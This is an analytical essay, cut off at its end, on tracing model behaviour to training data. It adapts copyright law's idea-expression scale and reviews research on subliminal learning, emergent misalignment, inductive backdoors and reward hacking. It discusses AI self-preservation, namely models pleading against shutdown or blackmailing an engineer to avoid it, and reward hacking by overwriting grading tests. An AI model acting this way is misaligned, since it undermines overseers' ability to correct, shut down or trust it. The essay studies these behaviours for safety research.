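Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on data that includes 400 stories about machines facing shutdown, and attribution ranks these stories highest for the model's pleas. The figures here are invented. The model pleads in 30% of trials after training on the original stories. It pleads in 5% when the stories are removed, and the rate stays at 5% when matched controls replace them. The stories therefore account for 25 of the 30 percentage points.

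The developer now prepares four rewritten versions of the set. For the lighthouse story, they might look like this.

- **Paraphrase.** Marta, the lighthouse, the ships and the order of events all stay, but every sentence is new.
- **Scene.** A computer that runs railway signals learns that it will lose power at dawn. It asks the night guard to wait, because some of the trains are still out.
- **Plot pattern.** A machine about to be switched off asks for time to finish its work. In one story it runs a greenhouse and wants another week for the seedlings.
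- **Broad theme.** Someone who faces an ending wants to go on. An old baker hopes for one more winter in the shop.

The developer trains a fresh copy of the model on each version and counts the pleas, using the same prompts throughout. The surviving share of the effect is

surviving share = (rate with the rewritten stories − 5) ÷ (30 − 5)

For the scene version, a rate of 27% gives 22 ÷ 25, or 88%. The table also includes a second model, which has the same rates as the first with and without its original stories but responds very differently to the rewriting.

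| What the training stories keep | Model A: pleas | Model A: surviving share | Model B: pleas | Model B: surviving share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 30% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 29% | 96% | 9% | 16% |
| Scene | 27% | 88% | 7% | 8% |
| Plot pattern | 22% | 68% | 6% | 4% |
| Broad theme | 8% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| Nothing (controls) | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

An ordinary removal experiment wouldn't distinguish these models, since both drop from 30% to 5%. Model B loses 84% of the effect when the wording changes, so it was mostly reproducing text from the stories, and deleting or rewording them would nearly eliminate the behaviour. Model A loses only 4% when the wording changes, so a search for copied sentences would miss nearly everything it had learned.

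Model A's largest drop, 56 points, comes between the plot pattern and the broad theme. Stories about the baker and others like him restore only 12% of the effect, so the model has learned something closer to "a machine facing shutdown asks for more time" than to a general wish to survive. A developer who labelled the cause "self-preservation" might filter out hospital dramas and prison memoirs, with little result.

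This is still too coarse, because the baker is human and asks nobody for anything, and either difference from the greenhouse computer could account for the 56 points. To separate the two differences, the developer could add a version where a clerk about to lose his job asks for time to finish his work, and another where a machine hopes to continue but makes no request. Hand's scale has no natural steps, so the developer has to choose where to divide it. Unlike a judge, the developer can add a division wherever the rates fall steeply and doesn't have to pick a single point as the boundary.

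A high surviving share, such as Model A's 96%, shows that the original wording was unnecessary for the pleas, but that wording might still have been enough to produce them without the plot. The developer could test this by keeping the sentences and changing what they mean. For example, "Leave me the night, Marta, for I have not finished counting the ships" could come from a harbour clerk who wants an extra shift. If stories like that also produced pleas, wording and plot would each be sufficient, and changing only one of them would not stop the behaviour.

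### What rewriting can introduce

The worst mistake would be to replace a memorised text with another text that the model can memorise. Suppose Model B learned its line because the lighthouse story appears in the data fifty times. If the developer replaces all fifty copies with the same paraphrase, the model may learn the new line just as well and recite it when threatened. The rate would stay near 30%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the wording didn't matter. Each copy therefore needs its own rewording. Shilov and colleagues found that even varied copies can reinforce one another, so the developer should also search the model's pleas for sentences from the rewritten stories.

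The new texts also carry traces of whoever wrote them. A developer would almost certainly use a language model to rewrite 400 stories in several versions. An assistant that tends to plead might pass on that tendency through any story it rewrites. Similarly, sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' study depended on which models had written the training answers. The same model should therefore rewrite the controls in the same way. If the rewritten controls gave a rate of 7% in the example, the broad theme's 8% would be only one point higher, and its surviving share would fall from 12% to 4%.

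Rewriting can change how strongly a text makes its point. A model told to "keep only the theme" may write a short parable that states the moral outright, which could influence training more than a long story that only implies it. Vetter and colleagues also found that the form of a text matters. The versions should therefore match in length and form, and people who don't know the experiment's purpose should rate how explicit each one is.

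Rewritten stories may also keep details they should lose. "Scene" versions of the lighthouse story could still mention ships, or give every keeper a name like Marta. Automated judges like those Scharrenberg and Sun built could check for these details. A simpler check is to give a reader one rewritten story and ten originals. If the reader picks out the source of a "broad theme" version more often than one time in ten, the version keeps too much of the original.

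Well-known stories pose a harder problem because the base model may have memorised lines from them in pre-training. Fine-tuning on a paraphrase of HAL 9000's last scene, for example, could strengthen the model's memory of the original lines, even though none of them appears in the new data. Scrubbing the fine-tuning set wouldn't prevent this. The procedure gives its clearest answers for stories that the base model can't have seen, which in practice means newly written ones.

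### Trials, training runs and cost

A reliable estimate needs many conversations and many training runs. With 1,000 conversations per version, the 3-point difference between rates of 8% and 5% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the surviving share for the broad theme could be anywhere from about 3% to 21%. With 200 conversations per version, the margin is nearly 5 points, and the result is compatible with no effect.

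More conversations with the same model don't show what another training run would have produced. Suppose the rate of pleading varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point difference between Model A's scene and plot versions, the developer would need about 23 runs of each, or 138 runs for all six conditions in the table. The same comparison would take more than 500 runs per version if runs varied as much as Nautiyal's three runs with a planted word did.

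Matching training runs by random seed cancels out part of the chance variation between them. For each model trained without selected recordings, Han and colleagues trained another with the same seed but without randomly chosen recordings. The same method would work for rewritten stories, although different texts will always disturb the training a little.

These numbers are realistic for fine-tuning a small or medium-sized model, where a run may take hours, but not for pre-training a large one. With the component models that Dai and Gifford designed, a researcher could remove data without retraining, but would still have to train new components to replace a story with a rewritten version. Nobody has shown that the design works for a large language model.

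A developer with a small budget could leave out most of the scale. Three conditions (the originals, fresh paraphrases and controls) are enough to tell Model A from Model B. Their rates after paraphrasing are 29% and 9%, so three runs of each would normally reveal the difference, even with a standard deviation of 6 points. This would show whether the model is reciting, but finding out which plot or theme it has absorbed takes the other hundred runs.

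## Where does the comparison with copyright law fail?

The procedure takes its steps from a test that courts developed to settle property disputes. A developer who wants to know why a model pleads against being switched off has a different purpose, and parts of the test are poorly suited to it.

### Ownership and causation

Copyright law determines what an author may own, while attribution is meant to find what caused a model's behaviour. If the copyright in the lighthouse story expired tomorrow, a model that recites it would still recite it. Copying can also be certain without being illegal. The tattoo artist Kat Von D traced a photograph by Jeff Sedlik to make a photorealistic tattoo, which explains why the tattoo looks as it does. According to Haug Partners' *Intrinsic Test Called into Question as Ninth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict*, the jury nevertheless found that the two images did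 not share a substantially similar "total concept and feel".

The best reply is that the law already separates whether the defendant copied from whether the defendant took too much. *Proving Copying* (Balganesh and Menell, 2022) explains that similarity is used first as evidence of copying, and then separately to judge whether too much was taken.

Courts have often confused these two uses, partly because some call both of them "substantial similarity". Under the inverse ratio rule, the stronger the proof that a defendant had access to a work, the less similarity a court needs to infer copying. That is sound reasoning about causes, but some courts also accepted less similarity as enough for infringement, as if easy access to a book made a vague resemblance to it unlawful. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, abolished the rule in 2020. Balganesh and Menell think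 it should have corrected the mistake and kept the rule. A researcher makes the same mistake by calling a passage "copied" because its influence score is high. The score is evidence that the passage affected the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the effect came from the passage's wording or its plot.

The legal scholar Buccafusco argues that copyright law should stop excusing independent creation and look only at similarity and difference. Whether or not this would be good for authors, it would make the law useless for attribution, because it would treat coincidental similarity as copying.

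Even the law's idea of a cause differs from a researcher's. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) illustrates its objection to near access-freeness with an invented poet, Shmeats. Someone who copied Shmeats's ode can't escape liability by arguing that they would otherwise have copied Keats's. Legal causation depends on the path the copying took, whereas a removal experiment tests what would have happened without the document. When the training data holds ten copies of the lighthouse story, removing them one at a time identifies none of them as a cause, and there may be no fact about which one the model used. So a developer can borrow the law's distinction between causing and taking too much, but has to define "cause" separately.

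### Causes that don't resemble their effects

Every level of Hand's scale, from exact words to broad theme, is a kind of resemblance, so the scale has no place for a text that changes a model's behaviour without resembling that behaviour. This happens in subliminal learning, where a model acquires a trait from data whose meaning has nothing to do with that trait.

Alex Cloud and colleagues published the main experiment in *Nature* in 2026. They used distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the output of another (the teacher). The usual version has four steps, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail.

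1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The student trains on the remaining lists, without ever seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The preference also passed to the student through computer code. A teacher that gave harmful answers produced a student that did too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

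Cloud and colleagues' theory starts from the weights that the two models share. Say the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small shift d, which includes the love of owls. Take any prompt, and let a be the list of slopes that gives the change in the model's output for a small change in each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about a · d. If the student takes one training step to reduce that difference, a simplified calculation gives

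movement towards the teacher = step size × (a · d)²

A square is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves the distance unchanged. For example, suppose d = (1, 2) and a = (3, −1), so that a · d = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights move by (0.3, −0.1). The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the movement along d is still 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. Training on the teacher's numbers can therefore pass on its preference for owls, because the same weights produce both.

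The theory suggests that teacher and student must start from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this isn't strictly necessary. They trained many students from Pythia models with 160 million weights and compared them with control students whose teachers had no preference.

| What teacher and student have in common | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
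| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of the data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect survives between different models, but it is usually far weaker.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one of their tests, a student model named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the conversation opened with the same standard instruction as in training, but only 12.9% without it, close to the 8.9% of an untrained model. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) and Tang and colleagues both report transfer when all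 the weights are trained. The effect is real, then, but its strength depends on training details that a developer could easily change without noticing.

The signal may be partly a matter of wording. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then drew new lists at random with those frequencies. The random lists kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo, another family of models. These frequencies are a surface feature of the text, but no reader would connect them with owls, and a court comparing the lists with the student's answers would find nothing in common to protect or filter out.

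This weakens the inference from rewording. The procedure treats a behaviour that survives new wording as evidence for plot or theme. Yet *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that student models often still acquired the trait after the researchers paraphrased the prompts in the biased data. The procedure already guards against much of this by having one model rewrite both the stories and the controls. A second set of controls, written by a human or an unrelated model, would measure the signal. If the two sets of controls match in other respects, any difference in the rate of pleading would come from who wrote them.

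Attribution is less affected than the legal scale, because gradients don't depend on meaning. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, scored every token in such number lists with EK-FAC, the most refined of the influence approximations described earlier. For a model that had acquired a preference for dogs, training on only the top-scoring 10% of tokens had the same effect as training on all of them. The ranking worked less well for elephants. Scores for whole lists were unreliable, and for one of the three models they were nearly useless except with dogs.

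Divergence tokens, where teachers with different favourites would have written different numbers, gave a partial answer. They generally identified the signal better than EK-FAC did, but finding them requires other teachers to compare, and an investigator who doesn't know what trait to look for may not have any.

The objection holds against any procedure that starts by looking for resemblance. It is weaker for old stories about machines, which humans wrote, than for post-training data, much of which is written by other models that may share weights with the one being judged.

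### When the stock elements are the cause

Courts filter out stock elements when they judge copying, but stock stories about machines may be what shapes a model's character. Lee and colleagues give the example of an image generator that, when prompted for an "ice princess", produces women in blue and white with flowing hair and ice crystals. They look like Elsa from the film *Frozen*, mostly because any wintry princess has these features. Copyright law treats the features as ideas that anyone may use, even though some may have become standard only because of *Frozen*. A developer who filtered those out would overlook the film's largest effect on the model.

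The way out is to say whose contribution the developer is measuring. Two quantities are easy to confuse:

credit to a document = rate of pleading with all the data − rate without that document

credit to a corpus = rate of pleading with all the data − rate without any of the related documents

In the invented example of 400 shutdown stories, the model pleaded in 30% of trials when trained with the stories and 5% when trained without them. Suppose that removing any single story leaves the rate at 30%. Each story then gets zero credit, although the 400 together get 25 percentage points. Dividing those points equally would give each story a sixteenth of a point, but that figure would come from a rule for sharing credit, not from an experiment.

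Filtration gives the correct answer for the first quantity. If 399 other stories would have taught the model the same thing, the lighthouse story made no difference, so it is right to subtract what it shares with them. For the second quantity, the same subtraction removes the effect the developer wants to measure. The procedure measures the second quantity because its controls contain no threatened machines.

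A founding work needs a third comparison, with a world in which it was never made. Deleting the script of *2001* from the training data would barely affect what a model learns about computers that resist being switched off, because so many later works imitate HAL 9000. If nobody had made the film, some of those works would not exist either. Cohen's scrubbed dataset, which also leaves out everything derived from the original, comes closest to that world, but it lacks the stories that other writers would have written instead. This hardly matters for explaining a model's disposition, because the model learned from the texts that exist, but it would matter for deciding how much credit or blame HAL's creators deserve.

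The procedure's filter, which is based on effects, therefore meets the objection as long as the developer has chosen the quantity first.

### One work against thousands

A court usually compares two works, but the plea that Grosse and colleagues traced seemed to draw on a great many passages, none of them decisive. Suppose 10,000 passages each multiply the probability of a plea by 1.001. If their effects are independent, together they make the plea about 22,000 times as probable. Yet none of the passages would stand out in a ranking, and comparing the plea with each one in turn would reveal almost nothing.

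Copyright law sometimes looks beyond pairs of works. Lee and colleagues point out that courts sometimes compare a defendant's character with one who appears in many of the plaintiff's works. In 1995 a court sided with the owners of James Bond over a Honda commercial in which a handsome, unruffled hero and a beautiful woman escape a grotesque villain in a high-speed chase. The question was whether the commercial had copied the character of Bond, who appears in all the films. An artist's recognisable style also spans a body of work rather than coming from any one picture, and Lee and colleagues consider its legal treatment a difficult question.

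The Bond films had an owner who could say which works counted. Nobody owns the theme of wanting to go on existing, so a developer has to decide which passages about prisoners, patients and computers belong to it, and that decision can itself produce the result. If the developer removes too narrow a set, similar passages remain in the training data and the test shows no effect. If the set is too broad, the effect is large but explains little.

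Copying is also easier to prove than to rule out. Lee and colleagues observe that a plaintiff can prove copying in a training dataset by pointing to one copied work, whereas a defendant has to show that nothing in the dataset derives from the plaintiff's works. It is likewise easier to show that a plea repeats the lighthouse story than that it repeats no story at all. A failed search for the source is therefore weak evidence that the model generalised, and a developer needs to show that rewritten texts bring the behaviour back.

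One difference between the two fields is mostly practical. Experiments can treat a thousand documents as a unit, but researchers can't identify that unit by using Hand's method of reading two works closely.

### Readers who already know the answer

Hand doubted that anyone could fix the boundary between idea and expression, and judges are still unhappy with the tests used to draw it. When the Ninth Circuit upheld the tattoo verdict on 2 January 2026, two judges, Wardlaw and Johnstone, harshly criticised the test the jury had applied, according to Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Inks Affirmance for Kat Von D But Tattoos Bullseye*. That test relies on an ordinary person's overall impression, which experiments suggest depends on more than the works themselves.

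Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *Judging Similarity*, showed 152 people eight pairs of images and asked them to rate the similarity of each pair from 1 to 7. Everyone saw the same pictures and was told to compare only the works themselves. Some people also read a sentence saying that the second artist had copied the first work, while others read one saying that the second artist hadn't known of it. The average rating was 4.61 among those told the work was a copy and 4.28 among the others.

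Two pairs of rug designs accounted for much of this difference, and without them the result was only marginally significant. For a pair based on *American Gothic*, the averages were almost identical (4.83 and 4.84). The effect was therefore small and uneven, though it appeared in people who had nothing to gain from either answer.

A second experiment used a photograph and a copy of it. This time everyone knew about the copying and that a finding of similarity could make the copier liable. People who read that the photographer had spent two months preparing the shot gave an average similarity rating of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 6.7 among those who read that it had taken ten minutes. In the two-month group, 28.7% rated the pictures nearly identical (9 or 10), compared with 20.1% in the ten-minute group. Telling people that the copy had cut the original's sales by over 60% made no difference.

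Balganesh and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who know that a work is a copy may look harder for similarities, a form of confirmation bias. They may also want to punish copying, especially when the original took a lot of work. These tendencies don't always determine the verdict, since the jury in the tattoo case found no substantial similarity even though the artist had traced the original.

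Someone who reads a list of influential passages is in much the same position as the people who were told of the copying. A reader who knows that a story about a man in a desert ranked among the most influential passages for a plea against shutdown will look for what the two share, and will easily find that in both "someone wants to carry on". The reader probably has no desire to punish a plagiarist, but a researcher may well hope to find a striking theme. A language model acting as judge could be swayed in a similar way if its prompt describes the passages as influential.

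Ratings of pictures can't show how large this bias would be for texts, or whether models share it. A simple test would be to mix top-ranked passages with random ones of similar length and subject, then ask people and models to rate how closely each matches the reply. Some raters would see true labels, some false labels and some none. If false labels raised the ratings of random passages, raters would be finding themes because they expected to find them.

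Hiding the ranking from readers removes most of the bias. Retraining the model avoids bias in measuring the result, because the number of pleas doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the stories, but someone still has to judge whether a rewritten story has lost its plot. The evidence on bias counts most against published lists of influential passages that include commentary on what the passages have in common.

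### Categories without a human name

Hand's levels are descriptions a person could write down, such as "a machine asks for time to finish its work". A model may divide up its training data in ways that match no such description. The clearest evidence again comes from subliminal learning. *Subliminal Steering* gave the teacher its bias by adding a direction to its activations, and fine-tuning moved the student's activations in broadly the same direction. The paper treats the phrase by which people recognise the bias as a by-product of that direction.

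Researchers disagree about how far such directions follow human categories. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a teacher told to love tigers and one told to love lions need not produce similar data, because the link between an animal and a pattern of numbers is close to random. On this view, nothing about big cats would pass from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how much each of a teacher's traits raised the probability of each possible answer from the student. It found clear clusters of traits that spilled over into one another, which is hard to explain if the link is wholly random.

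Nief and colleagues noticed a smaller example of spillover. Models with a hidden preference for dragonflies often showed a preference for bees, also insects. Models with a preference for wolves often named the wolverine, a large weasel that resembles a wolf mainly in name, so the link between the two animals may be partly based on spelling.

A label can also identify the right subject but misdescribe the model's attitude toward it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the earlier studies used only teacher models that preferred the animal being tested, so the results could not show whether the student had acquired the preference or just the concept. A model may mention owls more often without preferring them. Similarly, training on shutdown stories might make a model more likely to talk about being switched off without making it more inclined to resist, and a developer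 who counted every mention as a sign of resistance would misread the result.

The procedure can work even if the model doesn't share Hand's categories, because it tests each description by retraining. If the effect persists after training on fresh paraphrases but disappears with every version based on a named scene, plot or theme, the paraphrases contain something that none of the descriptions captured. The developer would then know that the human labels had failed, but would still have no name for what the model had learned.

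## Do texts that share only a theme change how a model behaves?

Nobody appears to have retrained a model on the full series of rewritten texts, from paraphrase to broad theme. But several groups have changed one level while holding another fixed, then looked for behaviour that doesn't appear in the training texts. A model can't have copied such behaviour from those texts, so it must have learned something more general.

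### The same code after a different request

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples can cause broad bad behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on examples in which the assistant answers programming requests with insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) points out that none of the training examples contains generally harmful content.

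Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues describe in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure | Help with a programming task | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | Help with the same task | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

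The secure dataset shows that training on programming tasks isn't enough to cause the effect. The educational dataset is more revealing because it has the same answers as the insecure one and differs only in its requests. Similarly, if a harbour clerk spoke the computer's line in the lighthouse story, the same sentence would mean something different. Betley and colleagues suggested that the insecure dataset implies malicious intent, while the educational one has an innocent explanation. If they are right, the model learned more from what the code implied about its author than from the code itself.

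Dubiński and colleagues found that the innocent explanation protects against misalignment less than it seemed to. After they trained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they added a note to the same questions about preparing class materials for "legitimate purposes only", 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same note. The older GPT-4o hardly showed the effect (0.3%), so the effect depends on the model as well as the data.

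In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The misaligned answers went well beyond poisoned recipes, but they appeared only when the question was related to the subject of the training data.

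A model can therefore generalise to a wide range of behaviour but show it only in a narrow range of contexts. This makes the rewording test for the shutdown plea harder to interpret. If the pleas stop when the conversation moves away from ships and lighthouses, the model may have been reciting a story, or it may have learned a general pattern that appears only with certain subjects.

### An era or a person from a few facts

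In a later paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and other colleagues studied training data with no harmful content. They trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to act as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The model apparently learned the period from the bird names and applied it to unrelated subjects.

Another dataset from Dubiński and colleagues mixes 90 answers that fit the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions ask for the same unusual answer format. The researchers report that when a question asked for this format, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Without the format, it behaved normally. Many people like Wagner, and only the combination of facts points to Hitler, so comparing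 the model's behaviour with the examples one at a time would miss the cause.

Models trained on a theme don't always pick up the associations a person would expect. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' political answers changed a good deal, but mostly in the same way and with no clear partisan direction. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model avoided, or may have become less coherent. He used fewer than 100 examples for each model, so a larger set might still produce the political differences he expected.

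In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found thousands more cases like these by automated search. For each of eight behaviours, including resistance to shutdown and a nineteenth-century persona, they searched for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that would produce it in a model with 1.7 billion weights. They kept 6,575 datasets. A model trained on one of them, which contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

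When 21 machine-learning researchers read a selection of the datasets and guessed which behaviour each would cause, they were right in 63% of trials. Random guesses would have been right half the time, because many of the datasets cause several behaviours. A strong language model scored 86%. So texts can change a model's behaviour even when an expert can't see how the two are related.

Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain most of these cases. It works best between models with the same starting weights, and 72% of the datasets also affected all five of the other models tested, some from a different family. But the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict transferred less often (53%, compared with 84% for the easiest), and some effects disappeared when the researchers trained the same model again.

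Of the 64 datasets in the human study, 67% increased resistance to shutdown, although only eight were designed to. Ye and colleagues think that fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about being switched off, instead of giving disclaimers or stock refusals. If a developer trains a model on 400 stories about threatened machines and it starts pleading not to be shut down, the stories may have taught it a theme, or they may just have made it less likely to give its usual disclaimer. Training on the matched control stories described earlier would distinguish between these explanations.

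### Documents that describe conduct without showing it

Researchers can also train a model on texts that discuss a behaviour but contain no examples of it. Hu, Wright and colleagues did this at Anthropic in 2025 in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as by overwriting the grading test so that it always passes.

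The researchers had a language model write two large sets of documents. One describes a fictional setting in which Claude, Anthropic's assistant, often hacks its rewards, and the other a setting in which Claude never does. Neither set demonstrates the behaviour, and the two sets use words related to reward hacking and machine learning about equally often.

| Model | Reward hacking before | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which Claude doesn't |
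| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest in the main series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The two sets of documents moved behaviour in opposite directions, which their shared subject and vocabulary can't explain. They differ mainly in what they claim about Claude. The pattern didn't hold for every model, since one of the others showed no increase and another showed no decrease.

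This is evidence for the effect of something more specific than a theme, because the documents name the assistant and describe how it behaves. A story about a lighthouse computer doesn't describe the model trained on it. To test the theme alone, the researchers would have needed documents about cheating by people or by unnamed machines. They also used far more text than a few stories would supply, and most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens. After more realistic post-training, the most harmful effects disappeared almost completely and the others became much weaker.

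### Stories about well-behaved machines

Later work at Anthropic is closer to the theme of the shutdown plea. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional scenarios that offer an unethical way out of a difficulty. In one, a model about to be shut down can blackmail an engineer to prevent it. The researchers generated stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. None of these stories was specifically about blackmail, and many in a later batch were about ordinary difficult conversations.

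Training on the stories made the model less likely to misbehave in the test scenarios. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A story about an AI that stays calm with a rude customer has no plot or scene in common with a blackmail scenario, so the model seems to have learned something about how AIs behave in general.

However, the baseline model skipped this stage of training, and no model trained on matched stories in which the AI's character was unremarkable. Part of the improvement could therefore come from training on more text or on any stories about AI. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what the stories need to contain, and that any stories in which an AI is kind and ethical might be enough.

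The experiments with conversations are better controlled. Researchers trained a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant faces a temptation much like those in the tests and doesn't give in. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers to the same kind of prompts, in which the assistant still declines but also discusses its ethics and values. Training on the best version of these answers reduced the rate to about 3%. The assistant declined in both datasets, so the explanation accounted for most of the reduction.

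The model also improved when it trained on advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. The shared theme was clearly not enough on its own, since the effect depended heavily on how the assistant answered. In the full version, a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and misbehaviour in the tests fell to about 1%. Without that rewriting step, the rate was 19% with the same dilemmas.

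### Web pages about villains

All these experiments used text that models wrote or researchers assembled for the purpose. Vetter and colleagues asked whether pages people had already put on the web could cause emergent misalignment. Their study separates content from form more clearly than the others.

They began with four open models of 7 to 27 billion weights. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned, while good advice in the same fields caused almost no misalignment. The researchers compared the two versions of each model with a sparse autoencoder:

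shift in a feature = its average activation in the misaligned model − its average activation in the aligned model

The subtraction removes whatever both versions learned from the subject, such as medical vocabulary. Many of the features that increased had no obvious link to misconduct. Others were connected with manipulation, sarcasm or attempts to persuade a model to break its rules. The researchers selected about 30 candidates per model, and a fifth of these made a normal model misaligned when strengthened. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3, linked to requests for an "uncensored" or evil assistant, raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% after fine-tuning.

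The ranking of a million web pages described earlier used 23 of these features. For some features, the top pages included stories about fictional villains, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports of vigilantes that present harm as self-defence. The top pages for the sarcasm features covered many subjects and shared only a mocking tone. A search for texts about evil would miss many of those pages.

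To check the ranking, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 highest-ranked pages for a feature. This made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. They then tested whether the fine-tuning also changed the model's behaviour.

For three features, the researchers turned the pages into questions and answers in two ways. In the cleaned version, one model wrote a question for each page, and another, GPT-4o-mini, removed web clutter from the page while keeping its content and tone. In the synthetic version, GPT-4o-mini used the page only as a starting point for a new question and answer. They repeated both procedures with random pages. These are the results for Gemma 3 with 1,000 examples and the highest learning rate.

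| Pages used | Cleaned human text | New text by GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages that activate the "evil assistant" feature | 4.58% misaligned, 32.08% incoherent | 10.42% misaligned, 9.58% incoherent |
| Random pages | Few misaligned, many incoherent | 3.96% misaligned |

In the last column, GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets of answers in the same format, and only the source pages differed. Any effect of its own tendencies should appear in both figures, so the difference between 10.42% and 3.96% is evidence that the content mattered. The content also had an effect across models, since 10.83% of Gemma 2's answers were misaligned after it was trained on synthetic examples from the pages that Gemma 3's feature had selected.

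Vetter and colleagues conclude that content accounts for most of the effect. That holds for Gemma 3, whose rate of misaligned answers was 10.4% with the selected pages and 6.5 points lower with random pages. For Gemma 2 at the same learning rate, the rates were 6.25% with the selected pages and 3.75% with random ones, so content accounts for only 40% of the effect. These rates are imprecise because each test had only 240 answers, 30 to each of eight questions, so 10.4% is 25 answers. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high with the selected pages as with random ones (95% interval 1.53 to 3.51). But the researchers used one fixed random seed for training, so the interval probably doesn't cover the variation between training runs.

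### Form, phrasing or a change of content

The top row of the table is harder to interpret, because at least two things change between the cleaned human text and the synthetic text. The synthetic answers look like an assistant's replies instead of web pages, and a model wrote them. Vetter and colleagues leave open which change matters, and suggest training on human-written questions and answers about the same material.

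The content may have changed too. If GPT-4o-mini turned a fan site's description of a villain's actions into an answer in which the assistant recommends them, the synthetic example would demonstrate misconduct that the site only reported. Independent readers could check for this by rating whether the assistant in each answer describes, endorses or does something harmful.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence that format matters in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They converted the same content between advice and computer code. In one example, an assistant wrongly tells a user that a new exercise routine disqualifies them from giving blood, and the converted version puts this advice into a program. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Models had written the original data, so a switch from machine to human phrasing is unlikely to explain the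 drop.

However, training data doesn't need a question-and-answer format to change behaviour. Hu and colleagues changed it with documents, as did Kutasov and colleagues, who found that documents taught a model the facts in the constitution better than conversations did. Models wrote all of those documents, so machine phrasing could still explain the effect. But the documents also stated their message more directly than most web pages do, and there were far more of them than the 1,000 examples Vetter and colleagues used.

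Vetter and colleagues suggest an interpretation that would fit both their results and the Hitler experiment. A model may already have learned about villains in pre-training, and fine-tuning may only connect one of them to the assistant's role. Fine-tuning on a page about a villain would then have little effect, because the page adds little to what the model already knows and, unlike an answer written in the assistant's role, doesn't connect the villain to that role. The same page could still matter in pre-training, when the model is learning what villains are like.

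### A persona or a matter of distance

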